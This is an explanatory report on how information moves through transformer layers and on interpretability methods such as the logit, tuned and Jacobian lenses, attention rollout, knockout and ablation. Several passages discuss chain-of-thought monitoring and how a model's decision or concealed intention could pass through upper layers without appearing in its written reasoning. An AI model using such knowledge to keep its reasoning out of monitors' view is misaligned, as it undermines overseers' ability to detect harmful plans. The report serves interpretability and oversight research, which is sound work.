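# How information flows through a language model's layers during reasoning, and where safety-relevant decisions form

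## What does it mean for information to flow through a language model's layers?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar processing blocks called layers. Researchers who study information flow want to know which intermediate results the network forms, in which layer each one appears, and by what route it reaches the answer. Many current models also write out long passages of reasoning before they reply, so part of their computation happens inside the layers and part runs through text that a person can read. Because the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the layers, researchers have to examine both to find out when a model settled on refusing a dangerous request or concealing something from its user.

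### Tokens, vectors and the residual stream

Before text reaches the network, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The network keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position in the sequence. The starting vector comes from a lookup table, called the embedding, and encodes little more than which token is at that position.

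*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of what happens next. It calls the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream acts as a kind of shared memory. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

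After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through the network is called a forward pass. The software around the network picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model generates all its text this way, one token per forward pass.

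Elhage and colleagues analyzed a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can only guess the next token from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". It has no access to earlier tokens, so a transformer needs its layers to do anything more than this.

### What one layer does

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, write the update that a layer makes as two additions. With the attention term spelled out as Ferrando and Voita do in *Information Flow Routes* (2024), layer $l$ changes the stream at position $i$ like this:

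$$z_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k}\,\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{l,k}\, f^{l,k}\!\left(h_j^{l-1}\right)$$

$$h_i^{l} = z_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_l\!\left(z_i^{l}\right)$$

The term $h_i^{l-1}$ is the hidden state that the layer below outputs at position $i$. Layer $l$ carries it forward unchanged and adds the other terms to it.

The double sum is attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads, numbered by $k$, which work in parallel. Each head gives every position $j \le i$ a weight $a_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and the weights for one head add up to 1. The condition $j \le i$ means that no position can draw on a later one. The linear transformation $f$ determines what the head copies from position $j$. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is separate from where the head copies from, which the weights determine.

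The halfway result $z_i^l$ then goes into the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position independently. Adding its output to $z_i^l$ gives the hidden state that the next layer receives. The formulas omit a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which doesn't change which states depend on which.

Information flows from one hidden state to another if changing the first would change the second. The word "flow" is slightly misleading because no vector leaves its position. An attention head adds a transformed copy of one position's state to another's.

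For a text of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each, Kervadec and colleagues count 6,302 states and 5,022,103 dependences between them. Most of these dependences matter little for any one prediction. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, selecting about 0.1% of them was enough to recover the most likely next token, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass. So researchers need experiments to find out which of the routes in the architecture a particular answer used.

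### Two directions and a routing rule

Information can move up, through the layers at one position, or across, from an earlier position to a later one. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms vertical and horizontal for much the same distinction. The indices in the first formula show that every step across is also a step up, because layer $l$ at position $i$ reads the states $h_j^{l-1}$, which are the output of the layer below.

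Suppose a result first appears in the output of layer $l$ at some position. At later positions, layers 1 to $l$ read only the outputs of layers 0 to $l-1$ (counting the embedding as layer 0), and none of those outputs contains the result. Layer $l+1$ is the lowest layer that can read it, and from there the result can move to higher layers and later positions but not back down. It can reach the lower layers at later positions only if the model writes it as a token. This rule governs most of what later sections describe.

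Suppose a toy model with four layers and three positions has read a question about how many legs the web-spinning animal has. Position 1 is the last token of the question, and the idea "spider" forms there in layer 2. The table shows where the rest of the computation can use that idea.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | available | available | available |
| Layer 3 | available | available | available |
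| Layer 2 | formed here | only if written | only if written |
| Layer 1 | not available | only if written | only if written |

If the model writes some other word at position 2, layers 3 and 4 can still work with "spider" silently at every position, but layers 1 and 2 cannot. This matters because each layer has its own weights. If the link from spiders to eight legs were stored in layer 1, the model couldn't use it. Research on silent reasoning has found failures of this kind, in which a needed fact comes too late in the stack of layers. If the model instead writes "spider" at position 2, the word enters as an embedding below layer 1, so every layer can process it at positions 2 and 3.

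A result that first forms in the top layer can reach later positions only through the token the model writes, because no attention layer lies above it.

The written route also carries little information. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at ordinary precision holds about 40,960. A model can pass rich intermediate results up to later layers and across to later positions, but it sends only one token from its vocabulary back to the first layer. The choice of token has effects beyond the token's own content. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that phrases of recall coincided with shifts in the hidden states before the recalled details appeared in the text.

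### Is the text really the only memory?

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares generation to solving a problem on a whiteboard when the solver's memory is erased every ten seconds. In each interval the solver can read the board and add one word, so only what is on the board lasts. In the paper's notation, if $S_k$ is the text after $k$ passes and $M$ is the model, the next text is $S_k$ with the token $M(S_k)$ appended, and nothing else carries over.

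Real systems also keep a key-value cache, which stores certain vectors that the attention heads computed at earlier positions so that the network does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. Levy and colleagues correctly point out that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. But later positions can still use information that is not written in the text, because the stored vectors derive from hidden states that can contain results the model never put into words, as with "spider" in layers 3 and 4 above. In a model that reasons at length, something formed while it processes the question can pass directly to the final answer through the upper layers and leave no mark on the reasoning in between.

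### Why writing adds computation

This direct route cannot add steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps in one pass through a model of L layers. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel, but the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before is still L steps long.

Writing tokens lifts that limit, because each new pass starts again at layer 1 with the previous pass's output in its input. The longest path now goes through L layers, continues to the next position as a token, and goes through L layers again. After T written tokens, the path to the next token can be up to about (T + 1) × L steps long. In the toy model, the maximum is 4 steps in one pass and 12 after two written tokens. In a 32-layer model, it rises from 32 steps to 32,032 after a thousand tokens.

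This figure is an upper limit, because much of a written chain is connective wording and many tokens do not depend on the one just before. A chain also differs from a taller stack of layers. *CoTFormer* (2023) likens writing thought tokens to applying the same model repeatedly, except that each new token can attend directly to all the earlier ones. Theoretical work supports the count, with results on both the limits of a chain and what it makes possible. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that a sequential model whose depth grows in proportion to the length of the chain can simulate any transformer with a chain. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, while work by He and colleagues proves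 limits on what a model can do without its chain.

Layers are a rough unit for measuring sequential computation, since a single layer contains many operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. It defines "opaque serial depth" as the longest sequential computation a model can perform between one interpretable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer, every token counts as interpretable. The paper calculates an upper bound of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at the maximum text length, and 4,490 for the 1B version. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the larger model's figure. The bound limits how much sequential computation the model can do between tokens, but it doesn't show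 that the model does anything sophisticated with those operations.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if a harmful plan takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to do some of the reasoning in its written text, where a monitor might catch it. They caution that a harmful act may need little reasoning, and that the model may use the text differently from how a reader understands it.

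### Models that depart from the standard design

Some recent models have replaced the single additive stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a wider residual stream with learned mixing between layers, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a design in which each sub-layer reads selected earlier outputs instead of receiving their sum. These changes are awkward for researchers because, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) observes, most methods for inspecting a model assume one stream. In both designs, information within a pass still moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

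This limit does not hold in some other designs. In a recurrent network, information can step from one position to the next within the same layer, so the path it can take without passing through a written token lengthens with the text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a word. The whole hidden state then returns to the first layer, and people can't read it unless someone finds a way to decode it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the opaque depth in that case grows with the number of latent steps. This report's claims about written chains apply to models that reason in tokens.

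### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it responds. Its text consists of the question, the chain of thought and the final response. The same layers process all three at every position, and the model generates the chain of thought and the response with the same loop.

A model's chain of thought differs from its response in how it is trained. Developers train the response to serve its reader. In the usual reinforcement learning, as Korbak and colleagues describe it, no one grades the chain directly. Training shapes it only through its contribution to a final answer that earns a reward. The chain may therefore contain things that training discourages in the response, such as an intention to misbehave.

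A model makes a decision at a particular position in the text and a particular layer of the network. The position might be the last token of the question, a sentence halfway through the chain of thought, or the first word of the response. Research tools often show both in a grid, with positions along one side and layers along the other. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from the AI company Anthropic's interpretability researchers, uses this kind of grid. Under the routing rule, position and layer together determine which later computations can use the decision. If a 32-layer model settles on refusing in layer 20 at the end of the question, layers 21 to 32 at every later position can use that decision directly, while layers 1 to 20 can use it only after the chain of thought states it.

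## How can one read what a layer holds?

Anyone who runs an open model can record its hidden states, but a single number in a hidden state rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. Concepts behave more like directions, in that adding a certain vector to the hidden state strengthens a concept and subtracting it weakens the concept. Most methods for reading a layer look for such directions and differ mainly in how they find them.

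### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier for one property that the researcher chooses in advance. To build one for "this text is in Spanish", a researcher runs the model on passages in Spanish and in other languages, records the hidden state $h$ at the same layer each time, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{Spanish}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out close to 1 for the Spanish passages and close to 0 for the others. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A cruder recipe takes $w$ to be the average hidden state of one group minus the average of the other.

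A probe detects a property with a weighted sum, so it relies on the property lying along a direction. It also needs labelled examples that differ in that property and in little else. If most of the dangerous requests in a training set mention chemicals, a probe for danger may detect chemistry instead. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, notes that even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the information can be decoded, and the model may never use it.

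### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's own unembedding and applies it early, to the hidden state of a lower layer. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling step that comes before it, the reading at layer $l$ is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^l)\big)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since layers only add to the residual stream, this shows what the model would output if the later layers added nothing.

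*J-Space* includes a trial on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around the middle layers, the lens gave tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so that the direction for "spider" in a middle layer is the one the unembedding turns into "spider" at the top. When this is false, the lens can give the wrong word. Suppose a toy model's hidden states have only two numbers, and the unembedding has the vector (1, 0) for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider". At some middle layer the hidden state is $h = (1, 0)$. Its score is 1 for "web" and 0 for "spider", so the logit lens gives "web". But if the later layers rotate every state by 90 degrees anticlockwise, they turn (1, 0) into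 (0, 1), and the model outputs "spider". The middle layer in this model therefore encodes "spider" as (1, 0), which the logit lens decodes as "web".

Real models transform their coordinates in more complicated ways, but the effect is similar. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including the open models BLOOM and OPT.

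### The tuned lens

One remedy is to learn a translation from each layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The tuned lens inserts a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h^l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the lens's output matches the model's actual next-token probabilities as closely as possible. In the toy model, training could recover the rotation, and the lens would then correctly give "spider".

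The tuned lens rests on the assumption that the best predictor of the output is also the best description of what a layer holds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output. In one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was the planet Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the earliest layers, $A_l$ had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_l$, which is the same for every input.

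### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different translation, which they compute from the model's own response to small changes. Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $i$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at position $i$ and at later positions. For a small enough $\delta$, the shift at position $i'$ is approximately

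$$\frac{\partial h_{i'}^{L}}{\partial h_i^{l}}\;\delta$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The fraction is the Jacobian, a square table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in the earlier state changes.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to put a concept into words, and whatever this prompt happens to do with the concept. To keep only the first, the method averages over positions and prompts:

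$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\; i' \ge i,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i'}^{L}}{\partial h_i^{l}}\right]$$

The team used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text resembling what models see in their first phase of training. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model in most of the experiments, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) The result is one fixed matrix per layer. The lens multiplies the hidden state by this matrix and then applies the usual unembedding:

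$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h^l)\big)$$

The words at the top of the list are the ones the hidden state makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts.

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. This would be right if the later layers added nothing that depended on $h^l$. In the toy model the later layers do something else, and the Jacobian is the rotation itself:

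$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores are now 0 for "web" and 1 for "spider", so the J-lens gives "spider".

The same calculation gives a vector for each word. If $u_w$ is the unembedding vector for word $w$, the word's score, ignoring the rescaling, is $u_w \cdot (J_l h)$, which equals $(J_l^{\top} u_w) \cdot h$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) therefore writes the word's J-lens vector as $v_w = J_l^{\top} u_w$. In the toy model, "spider" has the vector (1, 0) and "web" has (0, −1). Researchers can use these vectors to edit a hidden state as well as read it.

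On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar.

### Why the average slope does better, and when it doesn't

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write. A fitted translation captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have not yet computed. A slope measures only the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, which is too small to trigger that later computation.

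Suppose the amount of "spider" in a middle layer is always either 0 or 1, and later layers write "eight" whenever it exceeds one half. "Eight" then always accompanies "spider" in the data, so a regression fits a slope of 1 and translates "spider" partly as "eight". The Jacobian instead measures the slope at 0 or 1, which is zero because a tiny change there doesn't cross the threshold, so it leaves "eight" out.

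This explanation has a limit, which follows from a result that Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply to the J-lens. Write $f$ for the function from a hidden state to the average of the present and future final states. If hidden states follow a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit. In the example above, if the states were normally distributed, some would fall near the threshold, where the slope is steep, and the average slope would match the regression slope. So Nanda's contrast between slopes and regressions depends on hidden states not being normally distributed. The tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in that it targets only the next token and learns a constant.

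Some evidence suggests that the departure from normality matters. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens", whose word vectors come from the average hidden state just before the model outputs each word. Under idealised assumptions, including normally distributed states, it would approximate the J-lens, but in practice it sometimes skipped ahead like the tuned lens.

The team compared the three main lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered the most concepts on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that chain two facts and large on several others, including rhyme planning and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens recovered the fewest. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so it is a poor choice for finding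 out when the output takes shape.

Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Nanda points out that versions that count only the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens. In his example, the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan". The next word is unlikely to be "basketball", so the J-lens detects the retrieval through its effect on a later word.

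The plain average is probably not the best, though. Yan and colleagues found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they built it from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects.

It is also unclear how small a model can be before the method stops working. A post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Some of this is unsurprising because the J-lens is known to be weak at predicting outputs, but the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on the task where its theory predicts an advantage.

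### Patchscopes

Lenses return single tokens. Patchscopes gets longer descriptions by having the model itself describe a hidden state. The researcher records the state $h_i^l$ while the model processes one text, then runs the model on a second prompt, such as an unfinished request to explain a word, and overwrites the state at a chosen position $j$ and layer $m$:

$$h_j^{m} \leftarrow h_i^{l}$$

The model continues its run from that point and completes the second prompt as if the inserted state had come from that prompt. If the state held "spider", the model might write a short description of spiders.

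The method assumes that layer $m$ can decode a state from layer $l$, and that the description comes from that state rather than from the second prompt. The second assumption is less reliable, because a language model will produce a fluent answer even when the state doesn't contain one. Gurnee and colleagues note that free-text methods of this kind can express relationships and longer phrases that the J-lens cannot. These methods also require more computation and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the hidden state.

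### The J-space

A J-lens reading ranks the whole vocabulary, but it doesn't say how much of the hidden state those words account for. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space to answer this. The vocabulary has more entries than the hidden state has numbers, so sums of word vectors with unrestricted weights may be able to build any hidden state at all, in many different ways. The definition therefore allows only a few words at a time, with no negative weights:

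$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{\sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_w \ge 0\Big\}$$

Here $S$ is any choice of at most $k$ words. The team usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because in the middle layers about 25 word vectors typically improved the reconstruction more than random vectors did. The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the hidden state minus that component.

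In the toy model with $k = 1$, the J-space consists of two rays from the origin, one through (1, 0) for "spider" and one through (0, −1) for "web". Despite its name, it is not a subspace in the usual sense, nor is it a region of the network. For the hidden state (1, 3), the nearest point on either ray is (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 3). The J-space component has only a tenth of the hidden state's squared length, but it is the part that corresponds to a concept. Real hidden states look similar in this respect, since in Sonnet 4.5 the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors explained.

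### Does the model report from the J-space?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) investigates whether these word vectors affect what the model reports by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it. Just before the model named a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens, and the model then answered "Soccer". This correlation alone doesn't show that the vector affected the answer. The paper notes that the vectors might only track the answer, as a scoreboard tracks a game without affecting it.

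The team therefore swapped the two words inside the hidden state. The swap puts the J-lens vectors of the old and new word side by side in a matrix $V$, reads off how much of each the state contains as $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), exchanges the two amounts to get $c'$, and writes the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(c' - c)$$

The swap leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. In the toy model, swapping "spider" for "web" turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The later layers rotate this into (1, 0), and the output becomes "web". In Sonnet 4.5, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

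The method selects these vectors for their effect on what the model says, so this result is less surprising than it looks. To test whether other directions that encode the same concept would work equally well, the team built a vector for each concept without the J-lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made of 16 word vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

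| What the team swapped | Trials with the new word in the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When the team held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values throughout the run, the remainder's small effect fell to zero, so that effect had gone through the J-space.

The team rescaled every change to the same size before applying it. A component with 6% to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made it much stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The experiment shows that J-space directions are far more effective at changing a report when the changes are equal in size, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an undisturbed run.

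In a second experiment, the team told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the vector for "lightning" while the model was still reading the question. The model said "lightning" when it had to name the thought, not at the start of its reply, which is harder to explain as the vector simply pushing the model to say a word. Across 100 concepts, the model named the implanted one in most trials. The J-space components of concept vectors worked nearly as well as the J-lens vectors, while the remainders rarely worked even at several times the strength.

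Evidence from outside Anthropic is more limited. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the swaps for verbal report on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found a positive but weak effect. They built their lens from 25 prompts, and Nanda expected some differences because the model was weaker.

### What the J-lens misses

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens shows up in fragments. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black", which a reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail could easily overlook. The template lens handles such words better, and its success rate stayed roughly constant for names of one to four tokens. However, someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

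A reading is also only a ranked list of words, which may put "spider", "legs" and "eight" near the top without showing how the model relates them. At some positions the top words make no sense, and the team can't tell whether these readings are noise or something they fail to recognise.

In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all readings are noisy. These layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be failing to read what they do hold. The second explanation is plausible because the lens uses a single matrix to approximate all the layers above, and Yan and colleagues found that in the open model Qwen3-8B the error from this approximation grows with distance from the output. In the final layers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, J-lens readings reveal little beyond what the model is about to output.

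### Readable information and used information

A correct reading can still mislead about what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named their own language, along with tasks that all depended on knowing it. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during every task. The team then swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

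The model must have used some representation of the language to continue in Spanish, but not the one that the lens displayed. The lens gave the same reading in all four tasks, but the model used the displayed representation in only two of them, and the reading alone was not enough to tell which two. Probes are at least as prone to this problem, because their training does not depend on what the model does with the information.

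A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show, so an empty reading is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

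## How can one tell which route the information took?

A lens or a probe may find "spider" in a middle layer at the end of a question, but neither can show how the word got there or whether the answer "eight" depended on it. To find out, researchers trace the connections between hidden states. Some methods only take measurements from an ordinary run of the model. Others change something partway through a run and measure the effect on the output. These interventions give better evidence of cause, but they can disturb the model in misleading ways.

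### Attention weights

The easiest evidence to get is the attention weights, because the model computes them anyway. The researcher looks up $a_{ij}$, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, for one head or averaged over all the heads in a layer. A large weight shows that the head took most of its input from position $j$, but not what the head copied or whether any later layer used it. Even with a weight of 0.9, the head moves very little from position $j$ if its transformation $f$ shrinks the state there to nearly zero.

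In higher layers, the attention weights are also hard to relate to particular words, because the state at each position already contains information from other positions. To check this, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between the attention weights and this measure was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

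### Why multiplying attention across layers misleads

Abnar and Zuidema proposed following the weights all the way back to the input, a method they call attention rollout. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along one connection. To get the share that travels along a path through several layers, it multiplies the weights on that path, and then it adds up all the paths between the same two points. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows with a small example, this sum is the same as multiplying the layers' attention matrices:

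$$R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}, \qquad \hat{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{l} + I\right)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the residual stream that stays at its own position. In the verb experiment, rollout worked well, with a correlation of 0.71 at the top layer. On a larger sentiment classifier, its correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights.

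In the verb model, every position could attend to every other. Models that generate text can attend only backwards, and there the multiplication builds up a bias towards the first token. Suppose a text has three tokens and no head has any preference among them. Position 1 can attend only to itself, position 2 gives a weight of 1/2 to each of two positions, and position 3 gives 1/3 to each of three. Leaving out the residual term, the first token's share at position 3 is 1/3 after one layer. After two layers it is

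$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.61$$

and after three layers it is 0.79. The first token gains because position 1 never takes in anything else, while every other position takes in a little more of the first token at each layer.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, prove a general version of this. They assume that each layer has one head, that information moves only through attention with no residual term, and that every weight on a current or earlier position is at least some $\epsilon > 0$. Let $r^l$ be the first token's smallest share at any position after layer $l$. Every position takes at least $\epsilon$ of its input from position 1, which contains only the first token, so the share left for all other tokens shrinks by a factor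 of at least $1-\epsilon$ per layer:

$$1 - r^{l+1} \le (1-\epsilon)(1 - r^{l}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r^{L} \ge 1 - (1-\epsilon)^{L}$$

If every position gives the first token at least 5% of its attention, then after 40 layers the other tokens' combined share is at most $0.95^{40}$, or about 0.13. The calculation assigns at least 87% of the flow to the first token, regardless of the text.

The proof needs a minimum only for the weight on the first token, so it also holds for long texts in which that weight stays above 0.05. Assuming the same minimum for every weight would limit the text to 20 tokens, since the weights at a position add up to 1. The missing residual term matters more. Including it, as in the rollout formula above, lowers the first token's minimum weight from 0.05 to 0.025 and its guaranteed share after 40 layers to 64%, which is still more than all the other tokens combined.

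A related problem affects models without the backwards-only restriction. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one position for each measurement. Each row of $R$ lists how much one position received from each of the inputs. They measured how far these rows differ with

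$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

and found that the rows grew more alike with depth. When $\kappa$ is close to zero, rollout gives nearly the same list of sources for every position, so it can no longer show which input went where. In a model that attends only backwards, the first row always assigns everything to the first token, so if the rows converge at all, they must converge on that.

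The product also leaves out the MLPs, the rescaling steps and the content that the heads copy, as Biccari and colleagues point out. A large rollout score for the first token is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on that token. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned of the bias and suggested correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

### Saliency

Saliency combines each attention weight with a gradient, which measures how quickly the output would change if the weight changed. The researcher runs the model, computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is low when the model gives the answer a high probability, and works backwards to get the gradient for every weight. A common score for the connection from position $j$ to position $i$ at layer $l$ is

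$$s_{ij}^{l} = \left|\sum_k a_{ij}^{l,k}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}^{l,k}}\right|$$

where $k$ runs over the heads. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. Because the gradient takes account of the copied vector and of all the later layers, a large weight on a useless vector gets a low score. A high score shows that the output is sensitive to small changes in the connection. Step-Saliency, a tool for studying faulty reasoning, pools scores of this kind over whole steps of a chain of thought.

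The estimate fails when small and large changes have different effects. In the earlier example, where "eight" appears once the amount of "spider" passes a threshold, removing the only head that supplies "spider" would change the answer. But the gradient is zero, so the saliency score is zero too.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout cuts the connection between two positions instead of estimating the effect of cutting it. The researcher chooses the positions and a band of layers, then sets the raw attention scores between those positions to minus infinity in those layers. Those attention weights become zero, and the remaining weights at the reading position grow so that they still add up to 1. The cut usually covers all the heads in several neighbouring layers, because information blocked in one layer could otherwise cross in the next.

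Researchers block attention between two positions and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. Suppose the probability of "eight" drops when the last position can't attend to "webs" in layers 10 to 15, but stays the same when the block is in layers 20 to 25. Then the answer depends on something that passes directly from "webs" to the last position in layers 10 to 15, although the experiment doesn't show what it is. If neither block has an effect, the information may still have travelled through a third position.

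Blocking an attention connection can also do general damage. For example, the third token in a text can attend to only three positions, including its own, so blocking one of them removes much of its normal input. A researcher can control for this by blocking an equal number of unrelated connections and comparing the effects.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component, such as a head, an MLP or a single direction in the hidden state, and measures how much worse the model performs. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros. Since later layers may never normally receive zeros from that component, researchers often use its average output instead, or its output on other text. A drop in performance shows that the intact model relied on the component.

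Hou and colleagues used ablation to check a description based on attention weights. They trained copies of GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest number in a list of 16. Averaged over many lists, the last position attended to the k smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the correct answer in the upper layers, which looked like a two-step procedure. Because such a pattern could exist without the model using it, they sorted the heads by whether they attended to numbers of a particular rank or to particular places in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most selective for rank caused a large drop in accuracy, whereas removing the 40% most selective for place made little difference.

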